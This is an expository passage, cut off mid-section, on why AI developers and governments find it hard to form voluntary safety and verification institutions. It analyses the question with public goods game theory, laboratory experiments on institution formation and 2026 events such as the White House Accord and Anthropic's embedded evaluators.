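# How AI developers and states form safety and verification institutions without a legal mandate

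## What a voluntary safety institution is and why forming one is hard

A voluntary safety institution is a standing arrangement for limiting some danger that no law required its members to create or join. It has rules, a budget or staff, and some way of checking its members. Other kinds of voluntary institution are common. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) mentions irrigation systems, forests and fisheries that use sanctions, and trade unions and employers' associations whose arbitration boards enforce rules on their own members. In AI, the potential members are the frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability) and the governments of the countries they work in.

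In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported that by September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had both publicly urged a slower pace of development. Amodei wanted government regulation to help bring it about, while Altman argued that companies would pace themselves. But there was no arrangement under which a company that slowed down could count on the others to do the same.

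### A promise, a practice and an institution

AI companies use the word "commitment" for three different things. The weakest is a pledge, a public promise to act in a certain way, whether or not anyone checks it. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord has no legal force. The signatories' promise to bring in outside auditors is also only a pledge.

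A practice that one company adopts alone goes further than a promise, because staff have to carry it out. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A policy like this requires staff to run tests and build safeguards, but the company that wrote it can rewrite it, and it binds nobody else.

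An institution needs rules that several parties share, people or money to apply them, and a way to find out who has broken them. The last of these requires verification, which means checking that a party did what it promised without relying on its word. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed on a small scale why a company's word may not be enough. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, and METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The report's argument relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought the survey's sample size and framing made it poor evidence about the overall level of risk.

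Even that was mostly a review of an argument on paper. To check what a company actually does, outsiders need to see its systems and talk to its people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to this kind of access. Embedded evaluators from outside organisations would work there much as employees do, verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, and report incidents. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The plan is hard to classify because it includes real checking but has only one member, and the evaluators' access depends solely on that member's promise. If several developers took in evaluators under common rules, they would form an institution in the full sense.

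### Degrees of voluntariness

A company may act unprompted, as Anthropic did with its embedded evaluators, or a government may convene the parties and invite them to sign, as the White House did with the Accord. Companies may also act because they expect legislation if voluntary action fails. The most likely example is from May 2026, when the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the announcement came one day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. In other cases the law requires companies to act, and AI Law Wiki (2026) contrasts the European Union's rules with the American testing agreements on this basis.

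Real cases do not always fit these distinctions neatly. The timing in May 2026 is suggestive, but testing agreements take time to negotiate, and Anthropic and OpenAI had held similar ones since 2024. The Accord was an invitation, but IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reported that its text includes a remark that turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

Safety arrangements can also become less compulsory. President Biden's executive order on AI placed requirements on developers. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, then in June 2026 signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new models before release. Developers can decline this review, so it seems to be only a partial return to Biden's policy, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes it as a full circle.

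The degree of voluntariness matters because it changes a company's alternative to joining. Without outside pressure, the alternative is to carry on as before. A company that expects a law will compare membership with being subject to that law, and may accept quite heavy burdens if the law's burdens look heavier.

### The public goods game

Economists study the underlying difficulty with the public goods game, in which contributions benefit everyone, so each player gains by letting the others contribute. Suppose four players get 20 tokens each, and each decides privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter adds 60 per cent to whatever is in the pot and divides the total equally among all four players, including any who put in nothing. Every token in the pot therefore brings each player 0.4 tokens. If each player puts in either everything or nothing, the results look like this:

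| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

The group does best when everybody contributes, but each player does better by holding back. If the other three contribute, a player ends up with 32 tokens by joining them and 44 by holding back. If nobody else contributes, a player ends up with 8 tokens by contributing and 20 by holding back. The difference is 12 tokens whatever the others do, because a player who puts in 20 tokens gets only 8 of them back. If all four players reason this way, each finishes with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have had if everyone had contributed.

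In the general version that Kosfeld and colleagues use, a player who starts with *w* tokens and contributes *g* ends up with *w* − *g* + *aG*, where *G* is the total contributed by all players and *a* is what each player receives per token in the pot. With *n* players, the dilemma exists whenever *a* < 1 < *na*, because each token contributed then returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the group. In the example, *a* is 0.4 and *na* is 1.6.

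The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two bad outcomes for a group that needs a shared good. In the first, nobody produces it. In the second, some members produce it inefficiently while the rest benefit without contributing. AI safety looks closer to the second, since some developers do spend money on it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that safe AI development is a collective action problem of this sort. If developers would all prefer a safer industry, but competition rewards each of them for moving faster, they will invest less in safety than they would like. The industry's reputation is part of the shared good. Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that even if its own models did no harm, a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping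 regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Rivals therefore share some of the benefit of a company's caution even if they are less careful themselves.

The game is only a rough model of this. In the four-player example, one holdout shrinks the pot by a quarter. In AI, one careless developer might do far more damage if the accident is bad enough, so a body that covers most of the industry could deliver much less than most of the benefit. The temptation to hold back may also be smaller than in the game. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, but they acknowledge that companies that enter a market late often do better. If speed is worth little, the 12-token gain from holding back shrinks or disappears. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though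 they do not believe this and warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling.

### The second-order free-rider problem

The obvious remedy is a referee who fines anyone who holds back. Suppose the fines are large enough that all four players contribute, and the referee charges 16 tokens. If they split the fee equally, each pays 4 tokens and ends with 28 instead of 20. But a player who lets the other three pay the referee ends with 32, while a player who pays the whole fee ends with 16, less than with no referee. Each player would therefore like the others to pay for the referee, just as each wanted the others to contribute in the original game.

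The temptation to let others pay for the institution that stops free-riding is called the second-order free-rider problem. Several game-theory papers describe it. One of them, *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014), classes systems of punishment with forests, oil fields and grazing lands, as things people can exploit without helping to maintain them. The players could also fine anyone who fails to pay the referee, and *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) treats this as one of the design details that can decide whether cooperation survives. But somebody has to run those fines as well. In setting out the standard theory, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000) described making the rules as a second-order dilemma and enforcing them as a third-order one.

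Replacing fines with a gentler mechanism does not remove the difficulty, which Kosfeld and colleagues point out applies to any mechanism that would solve the original problem. Unlike the referee in the example, a voluntary body can also discipline only its own members. A developer that stays out avoids both the fees and the penalties and still benefits from the members' caution. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (2025) describes a further problem of timing, in which early joiners bear the costs of monitoring with no guarantee that anyone will follow them.

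Many fisheries and trade unions police themselves, although the argument, taken at face value, implies that they can't. This may be partly because people care about fairness or expect to deal with one another again. Price is also part of the explanation. If the referee in the example charged 8 tokens rather than 16, a single player could pay the entire fee and finish with 24 instead of 20, so hiring the referee would be worthwhile even if nobody else contributed. Whether an institution can form therefore depends a good deal on how much it costs the people who would have to start it.

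### What an AI developer pays

**Staff and computing time.** In one week of July 2026 that Anthropic sampled, safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing, and about 12 per cent where AI itself carried out the research, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. The figures cover safety research in general, much of which a company might do without joining an institution. Members' engineers also spend time setting up access for outsiders and answering their questions, and the published percentages do not isolate that time. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic described safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and the returns on them as unclear, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported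 in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

**Delayed releases.** Under Trump's order of June 2026, a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with trusted partners. According to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, public release typically follows the partner phase, so the practical delay can be longer. A month is a long time in this industry; Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Governments also worry about delay. Trump had planned to sign a similar order in May but pulled back over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

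**Exposure of secrets.** Outsiders who test a model thoroughly learn things that competitors and foreign governments would like to know. The June order makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). Embedded evaluators increase the risk of exposure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would also add to the number of insiders with access to Anthropic's systems, and the company has warned investors that such insiders could be a route for theft, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

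**Legal risk.** Anthropic also told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause. In such a case, a favourable audit would be evidence of care, but a critical one that the company read and did not act on could be used against it. Agreements among competitors may also breach competition law, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

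A developer that joins a voluntary safety institution may lose ground to rivals that stay out. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the wider industry may not adopt similar safety measures, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. Wang and Soni cite analysts and experts who doubt that any leading developer would slow down if doing so risked giving its rivals an advantage.

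This last burden depends on who else joins. Hosting an auditor takes roughly as many staff hours whether or not a competitor hosts one too. But a month's delay harms a developer little if every rival waits the same month, and perhaps a great deal if none of them does. That may explain Anthropic's position. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as meaning that the company will take in embedded evaluators by itself but will slow down only together with the industry. In terms of the four-player game, hosting evaluators is a contribution small enough to make alone, while slowing down is like contributing 20 tokens when the other players may contribute nothing.

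These costs give a developer good reason to wait for others to go first, yet some have not waited. This raises four questions: who joins and who prefers to stay outside; what starts an institution when its first members bear the highest costs and cannot count on anyone to follow; whether penalties, private advantage, or fear of a law holds it together; and what causes it to fail.

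## The decision to found and join

Economists study who joins a voluntary institution by adding a founding step to the public goods game, in which players decide, before anyone contributes, whether to set up a body that will punish its own members for withholding contributions. Okada (1993) built the original model in *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements*, where the members also bargain over the penalty. Kosfeld and colleagues extended it in 2009. They fixed the penalty in advance, so the players determined only whether the institution formed and how many joined, and then had people play the game for money in Amsterdam.

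Kosfeld and colleagues noted in a 2006 working paper that most earlier experiments had avoided the second-order free-rider problem. The experimenters either excluded free riders from the shared good or applied the rules to everyone once a group had adopted them. Neither is realistic for a treaty on greenhouse gases or for AI safety.

### The three stages

In the participation stage, all players announce at the same time whether they are willing to join. In the implementation stage, the volunteers learn how many have volunteered and vote on whether to form the institution, which requires unanimous approval. In the contribution stage, all players decide how much to put into the shared pot. Members who withhold anything pay a penalty equal to the amount withheld, while outsiders can contribute as much or as little as they like. Members split the institution's running cost *c* equally.

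Volunteers lose nothing by coming forward, because they can still vote no after seeing how many others did. In practice, early joiners often lack that safeguard.

Once the institution exists, the penalty makes it best for members to contribute everything, and selfish outsiders contribute nothing. With *s* members, each member ends up with *a·s·w* − *c/s*, which is a share of the pot minus a share of the cost. Each outsider gets the same share of the pot, keeps the *w* tokens they started with and pays no fee, for a total of *w* + *a·s·w*. If there is no institution, nobody contributes and everyone keeps *w*. Founding therefore pays the members only if

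*a·s·w* − *c/s* > *w*

The smallest number of members that satisfies this condition is the minimum profitable size, *s*\*. In the experiment there were four players with 20 tokens each, and the institution cost 2 tokens to run. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player in one version and 0.65 in the other. The payoffs were as follows:

| Members | Each member (*a* = 0.4) | Each outsider (*a* = 0.4) | Each member (*a* = 0.65) | Each outsider (*a* = 0.65) |
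|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 11 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

With *a* = 0.4, two members would each get 15 tokens, less than the 20 they would have without an institution, while three members would each get 23.3, so *s*\* is 3. With *a* = 0.65, two members are enough.

The running cost also affects how many members an institution needs. With *a* = 0.4, a three-member institution is worthwhile if it costs less than 12 tokens, and a four-member institution if it costs less than 48. An institution that costs 20 tokens can therefore form only if everyone joins.

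### Why the theory predicts the smallest viable institution

This game has several equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. There is always one in which no institution forms. If every volunteer expects the others to vote no, a yes vote changes nothing, so each may as well vote no. This can happen even when all four players have volunteered and each stands to gain 11.5 tokens.

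An institution of any size from *s*\* upwards can also be an equilibrium. Okada points out in a later review that the players then have to coordinate on how many and which of them will join.

Kosfeld and colleagues narrow the possible outcomes by requiring strictness, which means that each player would be worse off by choosing differently at any stage. This excludes outcomes in which players vote no only because they think the vote is already lost, since switching to yes would leave them no worse off. Volunteers will then approve any institution with at least *s*\* members.

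That readiness to approve makes the four-member institution unstable. Any one of the four can stay out and collect 44 tokens instead of 31.5, because the other three will still go ahead to get 23.3 each rather than 20. With only three volunteers, a player who drops out ends with 20 instead of 23.3, because the remaining two would get only 15 each by going ahead and would vote no. Although every player would prefer to be the one who stays out, the prediction is therefore that exactly three join and the fourth free-rides.

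With *a* = 0.65, the same reasoning predicts an institution of only two members. The whole group would then earn 142 tokens out of a possible 206, which is about half of the available gain over having no institution. With *a* = 0.4, the three-member institution achieves about three quarters of the gain. So if a shared good becomes more valuable, the predicted institution may shrink, because fewer members need to join for each of them to benefit.

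This prediction depends on volunteers being unable to commit to rejecting a smaller institution. If they could commit to refusing any institution with fewer than four members, all four would join because each would be indispensable. A minimum participation requirement can provide this commitment. In the model of *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, players vote on such a requirement before deciding whether to join, and players who care only about their own payoffs choose an efficient requirement and then meet it.

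A group can also start small and recruit later. Okada describes a repeated version of the game in which a group can admit new members each round and has no running cost. A newcomer gives up 20 tokens and, with *a* = 0.4, gets back 8 for each player who joins at the same time, including themselves. Outsiders therefore gain only if at least three join together, and a single remaining outsider never gains by joining. Okada finds that patient players will keep enlarging the group until no further change could benefit everyone, which may still leave a few outside. This result assumes that members never leave.

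### Internal stability in environmental treaties

Economists who work on environmental treaties had reached a similar prediction some years earlier. No court can force a country to keep a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members want to stay in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied which treaties meet this condition. It is called internal stability, a term from research on cartels, and it means that no member would gain by leaving. Barrett also required that no outsider would want to join.

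He gave a worked example in a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem, and each decides how much to cut. Every cut benefits all ten, while the cost to the country making it rises faster than the cut. Countries that sign a treaty choose the cuts that are best for the signatories as a group. If nobody signs, each country has a net benefit of 3,800. If three sign, each signatory gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. An outsider that joined as the fourth signatory would get only 5,600, so none wants to join.

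If one of the three signatories left, the other two would reduce their cuts from 120 units to 80. The country that left would then get 4,600, the same as it had as a member, and Barrett assumes that an indifferent country stays in. The treaty with three members raises the world's total from 38,000 to 57,200. With all ten countries as members, the total would be 200,000, so the stable treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

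The two models deter leaving in different ways. In Barrett's, the remaining members do less when a country leaves. In the game of Kosfeld and colleagues, the departure of an indispensable member ends the institution. Barrett also tried other assumptions about costs and benefits, and the stable number of signatories ranged from none to all of the countries, so three is not a general result. But he consistently found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

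### Players who mind unequal payoffs

So far the players have cared only about their own tokens. If they also dislike unequal outcomes, the three-member institution looks much less attractive, because each member ends up with 23.3 tokens while the outsider has 44.

Kosfeld and colleagues model this with a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A player's satisfaction is their payoff, minus α times the average amount by which other players are ahead of them, minus β times the average amount by which they are ahead of others. Both averages include all the other players, even those with the same payoff. α measures how much a player minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead.

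With *a* = 0.4, a member of the three-member institution gains 3.3 tokens from it, but the outsider ends up 20.7 tokens ahead of the member. Averaged over the three other players, that is a disadvantage of 6.9 tokens. The member will prefer no institution if 6.9α is greater than 3.3, that is, when α is above 0.48. A player who minds a token of average disadvantage about half as much as losing a token of their own will therefore vote no.

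With *a* = 0.65, each of three members gains 18.3 tokens from the institution, while the outsider is still 20.7 tokens ahead of them. A member who votes no to avoid being behind now gives up more tokens, so the threshold is higher. Kosfeld and colleagues print it as 2.23, which is the value for *a* = 0.6, but their formula gives 2.66 for *a* = 0.65. The error doesn't affect the argument.

Two players with α above the threshold are enough to make the four-member institution stable. If there were only one, that player could stay out and leave the other three, who are more tolerant, to found the institution. With two, if anyone stays out, at least one of them is among the remaining three and will vote no, so nobody can expect to free-ride. Their dislike of unfairness thus gives them the commitment that selfish players lacked. But if someone stays out anyway, there may be no institution at all.

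β has a milder effect. A player with a β above 1 − *a* may contribute even as an outsider, because they are uncomfortable being ahead. Such contributions narrow the gap between outsiders and members, which makes it easier for members to accept a smaller institution.

### What players did in the laboratory

Kosfeld and colleagues recruited 164 people, of whom 88 played the version with an institution, in 22 groups of four. The other 76 played only the ordinary public goods game, for comparison. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds. The researchers avoided the word "institution" in the instructions and asked players whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute everything. The computer enforced the promise, so a member could not join and then contribute less.

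Where at least one player volunteered, as happened in nearly every round, groups went on to found an institution 43 per cent of the time with *a* = 0.4 and 61 per cent of the time with *a* = 0.65. About three quarters of these institutions included all four players, which is not what strictness predicts. The share of votes that succeeded depended heavily on how many had volunteered:

| Volunteers | Institution approved (*a* = 0.4) | Institution approved (*a* = 0.65) |
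|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

On average, volunteers put the chance that all four players would volunteer at 65 per cent with *a* = 0.4 and 61 per cent with *a* = 0.65. They put the chance of the minimum size at only 22 and 12 per cent respectively. These stated expectations make it unlikely that players were aiming for the minimum size and exceeded it by chance.

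The low approval rates partly reflect the unanimity rule. If three volunteers vote independently and each votes yes 61 per cent of the time, all three will vote yes only 23 per cent of the time. The figure for three volunteers is therefore compatible with most individual votes being in favour. When everyone has a veto, fairly common reluctance is enough to block approval nearly every time.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to fairness, and field studies of shared land and water give this explanation some support. One researcher they quote observed that groups who feel cheated stop investing in the upkeep of a commons and may even vandalise it. But a selfish player could also vote no to pressure the outsider into joining. With *a* = 0.4, each member loses 3.3 tokens in the round when a three-member institution is rejected. If the rejection persuades the fourth player to join,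 each member gains 8.2 tokens in every later round, so a single round more than makes up for the loss. With *a* = 0.65, the loss is 18.3 tokens and the later gain is 13.2 a round, so the tactic is less attractive. Fairness and pressure both predict fewer rejections in the second case, so approval rates alone are not enough to distinguish them. Average contributions also dropped in the last round, which may mean that some players had been considering future rounds.

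With *a* = 0.4, the option to found an institution more than doubled average contributions, from 5.0 tokens to 10.6. With *a* = 0.65, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because people were already contributing a lot without an institution. In this version, failing to found an institution may even have lowered contributions. Players in groups that could have founded one but did not averaged only 8.5 tokens, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, though the statistical evidence for this difference is marginal.

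These results are fairly typical. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviewed 20 years of experiments in which people chose their own rules. Cooperation tended to be higher under rules that players had chosen than under the same rules imposed from outside. But many players failed to adopt the rules and often did badly as a result, so the review does not conclude that letting people choose is better. It identifies the main obstacles as the cost of the institution, remaining opportunities to free-ride and too few chances to learn. The effects of fairness may also be specific to small groups, since *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2023) did not find the same effects in larger ones.

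### Unequal players

The four players in the Amsterdam experiment were identical, so equal duties gave them equal payoffs. When players differ, someone has to decide which rule is fair. Kube, Schaube and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents*, using 282 people in Bonn. Most of them voted on an institution, and the rest played without one. Each group had three players with 20 tokens each. In some groups, every player got back two thirds of a token for each token in the pot. In others, two players got back three quarters of a token and the third got half.

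The voting groups could adopt one ready-made institution. Adoption was free but required a unanimous vote. The institution bound all three players, so nobody could stay out while the others went ahead. One version required everyone to contribute all 20 tokens. Another required 20 from two players and only 8 from the third, who in the unequal groups was the player with the low return.

| Players | Required contributions | Payoffs if adopted | Share of votes that adopted it | Average contribution |
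|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20, 20, 20 | 40, 40, 40 | 87% | 18.2 |
| Equal | 20, 20, 8 | 32, 32, 44 | 27% | 11.4 |
| Unequal | 20, 20, 20 | 45, 45, 30 | 56% | 14.2 |
| Unequal | 20, 20, 8 | 36, 36, 36 | 77% | 13.9 |

Players adopted the institution most often when it gave everyone the same payoff, whether or not it imposed the same duties. In the unequal groups, high-return players cast 96 per cent of their votes for equal duties, but low-return players cast only 60 per cent of theirs that way. When the players were equal but the duties were not, even those with the lighter duty voted no about a third of the time, although they would have come out ahead.

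These votes are better evidence of a concern for fairness than the ones in Amsterdam, because a player could not hope to bring in an outsider by voting no. But low-return players also had little to lose by voting no. In unequal groups that had no institution on offer, people still contributed something, and low-return players earned 26.8 tokens on average. A low-return player who turned down a payoff of 30 could therefore expect to lose only about 3 tokens, while each high-return player would lose around 16. Low-return players who reported a stronger dislike of being treated unequally were more likely to vote no, but the correlation was only 0.11.

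Adjusting the duties won over the low-return players, who then voted yes 94 per cent of the time. Total contributions did not increase, because the institution formed more often but required less when it did, and the two effects cancelled out almost exactly. A founder who cares about reliability might still prefer the adjusted version, since it was in force more often.

Differences between players also affect who can lead. Barrett thinks differences between countries make it easier to see how a treaty gets started, because the countries that gain most have a reason to go first. But such differences may weaken enforcement. Reuben and Riedl's *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* compared ordinary groups with "privileged" ones, in which at least one member gains from supplying the shared good even if nobody else contributes. When players could pay to punish one another,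 punishment was less effective at raising contributions in the privileged groups, and it was aimed less precisely at the worst free riders.

*Endogenous Institution Formation for Public Good Provision* extends the model of Kosfeld and colleagues to players who differ in wealth and in how much they value the shared good. It finds that each member must value the good enough to justify their share of the contributions. When the players decide one after another, going first is an advantage, because an early player can stay out and leave the others to found the institution. In the four-player example with *a* = 0.4, a selfish first player would publicly refuse to join. The institution then needs all three of the others, so they join, and the first player collects 44 tokens.

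Joining can also reveal a player's preferences. In a model and experiment by Upadhyay (2025), players differed in how much they cared about whoever had the lowest payoff, and each knew only their own preference. Adding a stage in which they could form a coalition sorted them by this preference and raised contributions.

### AI developers as players

Like the laboratory players, frontier developers are few, so each can see who else has joined, and one refusal makes a real difference to the rest. Whether or not its executives and staff care about fairness, a company in a race has a practical reason to mind being behind. A rival that stays out of an institution can spend the money and time it saves on a better model and take customers. A developer that expects to lose half a token later for each token of average disadvantage now will vote like a player with an α of 0.5, and so will reject the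 three-member institution in the example with *a* = 0.4.

Anthropic's apparent unwillingness to slow down without the rest of the industry looks a bit like this. An outside observer can't easily tell whether such a company thinks a partial slowdown would be unfair, would leave it too far behind, or would achieve too little to justify the sacrifice. The same ambiguity arises in an example Kosfeld and colleagues take from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. They compare their players' rejections to the position of Australia's environment minister, who doubted in 2001 that the protocol could succeed without the United States. His doubt may have been about effectiveness rather than fairness.

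The absence of some players seems to matter less when a commitment demands little. Six executives signed the White House Accord even though others who had met Trump did not. Signing committed them to little, so they gave up little advantage to those who stayed out.

Developers differ in size, finances and how close they are to the frontier. Hosting ten auditors would burden a startup more than Google, while a month's delay may hurt the leader more than a company already a year behind. The Bonn results suggest that the company that benefits least would resist identical duties, and that lighter duties could persuade it to join. In AI, lighter duties raise two problems that did not arise in the experiment. The players in Bonn knew one another's returns, but a developer can exaggerate its costs to get easier terms. And if the danger is a single catastrophic accident, the company with the lightest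 duties may be the one that causes it.

**Imperfect enforcement.** In the main experiment a member could not cheat. Kosfeld and colleagues had another 52 people play a version in which members could hold back but were certain to face a penalty large enough to deter them. These players learned more slowly, but the results did not otherwise differ significantly. Real inspectors miss some violations, so the expected penalty has to exceed what a member gains by holding back, which is 1 − *a* for each token, or 0.6 in the first version of the game. The penalty there is one token for each token withheld, so it deters a selfish member only if the chance of being caught is above 60 per cent. A developer that doubts whether the inspectors will catch its rivals has less reason to join, since it may be paying for an institution whose other members hold back.

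Founding an institution need not be a joint decision. *An individualistic approach to institution formation in public good games* (Ramalingam, Godoy and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which each player chose separately whether to acquire the right to punish others, and individuals acting alone were able to raise cooperation. Companies have few comparable powers over their competitors. A developer can open itself to inspection, but it cannot send inspectors into a rival's offices.

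The players in Amsterdam needed practice. In the first round with *a* = 0.4, only 26 of the 44 players volunteered. Over the first ten rounds, groups in which all four had volunteered voted the institution down about half the time, although every member would have gained from it. In the last five rounds, 94 per cent of such votes succeeded. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019) reports that, across many studies, people are similarly reluctant to vote for punishment at first but come to support it if they can vote repeatedly and see how each set of rules performs. In the paper's own experiment, groups of five could vote for the power to expel low contributors, and support for this also grew over time.

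When a vote failed in these experiments, players lost a few tokens and started the next round with a full endowment. AI developers may get some similar practice from small incidents and failed pledges. But if the first serious failure is an irreversible disaster, the relevant comparison is the early rounds, when players often rejected institutions that would have made them all better off.

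## Reaching a critical mass

Unlike the volunteers in Amsterdam, the founders of a real institution usually have to commit before they know how many others will join. If the institution works only once enough others have joined, nobody may want to join early, and an institution that would be stable once built may never start. The critical mass is the share of potential participants above which joining is worthwhile and below which the institution falls apart.

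### A group that pays its own monitors

*Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* models the difficulty with 20 players who share a pool of resources. A defector takes a share of the pool but puts nothing in. A contributor puts in 1 unit. A contributor-monitor also puts in 1 unit and makes five checks on other players, spending 0.1 units on each check. In return, the monitors divide a fifth of the pool among themselves. A defector loses 1 unit each time a monitor catches them, so each monitor raises a defector's expected fines by a quarter of a unit.

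All 20 players get equal shares of the rest of the pool whatever they do, so the table leaves that share out. It gives what a player in each role would gain or lose in four different groups:

| Monitors | Other contributors | Defector | Contributor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.00 | −1.30 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.00 | −1.30 |
| 5 | 15 | −1.25 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| 8 | 12 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

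Players in this model copy whoever is doing better rather than planning ahead. A lone monitor does worst, so others copy the defectors and the monitor soon gives up. With five monitors, players do better by contributing than by defecting, and they start to switch. The pool then fills up, monitoring becomes the role with the highest payoff, and more players take it on until there are eight monitors and the two roles have equal payoffs. This state is stable because nobody gains by changing role, but the state in which everyone defects is also stable.

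The threshold between them is roughly a fifth of the group, because contributing is better than defecting once there are more than four monitors. Crossing it doesn't guarantee success, since five monitors with no other contributors do slightly worse than the defectors around them, and some may give up before enough players have switched. If each check costs 0.5 units instead of 0.1, the institution fails from almost any starting point.

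The original version of the model comes from Powers, Ekárt and Lewis (2018), in *Modelling Enduring Institutions*, who derived a formula for the threshold. Contributing pays when the share of monitors in the group exceeds

*C* / (*p* × *s*)

where *C* is the cost of contributing, *p* is the number of checks each monitor makes and *s* is the fine. (This *s* is not the number of members, as it was in the Amsterdam game.) Here the threshold is 1 / (5 × 1), or a fifth. Doubling either the fine or the number of checks would halve it. An AI institution could therefore start with fewer founders if its inspectors could each cover more companies, or if being caught cost a company more.

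Powers and colleagues also found that a stable institution is possible if the group pays its monitors from the common pool. With the values used in their model, the group has to set aside at least a tenth of the pool. If each player instead decides separately whether to pay a monitoring fee, the second-order free-rider problem returns and selfish players pay nothing.

A stable institution isn't necessarily worth having. In the 2025 version, fines keep a group of 20 contributors stable even though it ends up slightly worse off than a group of 20 defectors. The pool pays out only what players put in, and the contributors also have to pay for the checks. Powers and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a contribution adds more to the pool than it costs the contributor.

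### How misjudging the risk can help

So far the players have known exactly what fines to expect. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* also examines players who misjudge them. If everyone overestimates the fines by half, contributing looks worthwhile with three monitors rather than five. If everyone underestimates them by a quarter, it takes six.

Random errors in players' estimates of the expected fine lowered the critical mass. Each player multiplied the true expected fine by a random factor, which ranged from a quarter to four in one version and from an eighth to eight in another. Overestimates and underestimates were equally common. The wider range lowered the critical mass more.

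This happens because players can't underestimate an expected fine by much when it is already close to zero. Suppose there are two monitors, so the true expected fine is 0.5. A player who estimates it accurately will defect, as will one who thinks it is 0.125, but one who thinks it is 2 will contribute. Below the threshold, only large overestimates change what players do, by turning defectors into contributors. These contributions help pay for monitors, which gives players with more accurate estimates a reason to join.

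This noise, which the paper describes as unbiased, is balanced only in ratio terms. If one player divides the fine by four and another multiplies it by four, their average estimate is about twice the real fine, so part of the effect is probably due to players overestimating the fine on average. When the noise instead adds or subtracts a fixed amount, groups move unpredictably between the two states and can lose an institution as well as gain one.

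Frontier developers have lawyers and can find out how many inspectors a new body employs, so they are unlikely to overestimate its powers for long. They may be much less certain what a government will do if voluntary action fails. A new institution is perhaps more likely to benefit from developers overestimating the chance of legislation than from them overestimating what its inspectors can do.

### Groups of four, eight and twelve

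The critical mass in this model is a proportion of the group. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld tested whether the group's size also matters. They ran a version of the Amsterdam game with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. Each student had 10 points a round for 20 rounds, and an institution cost each member 1 point.

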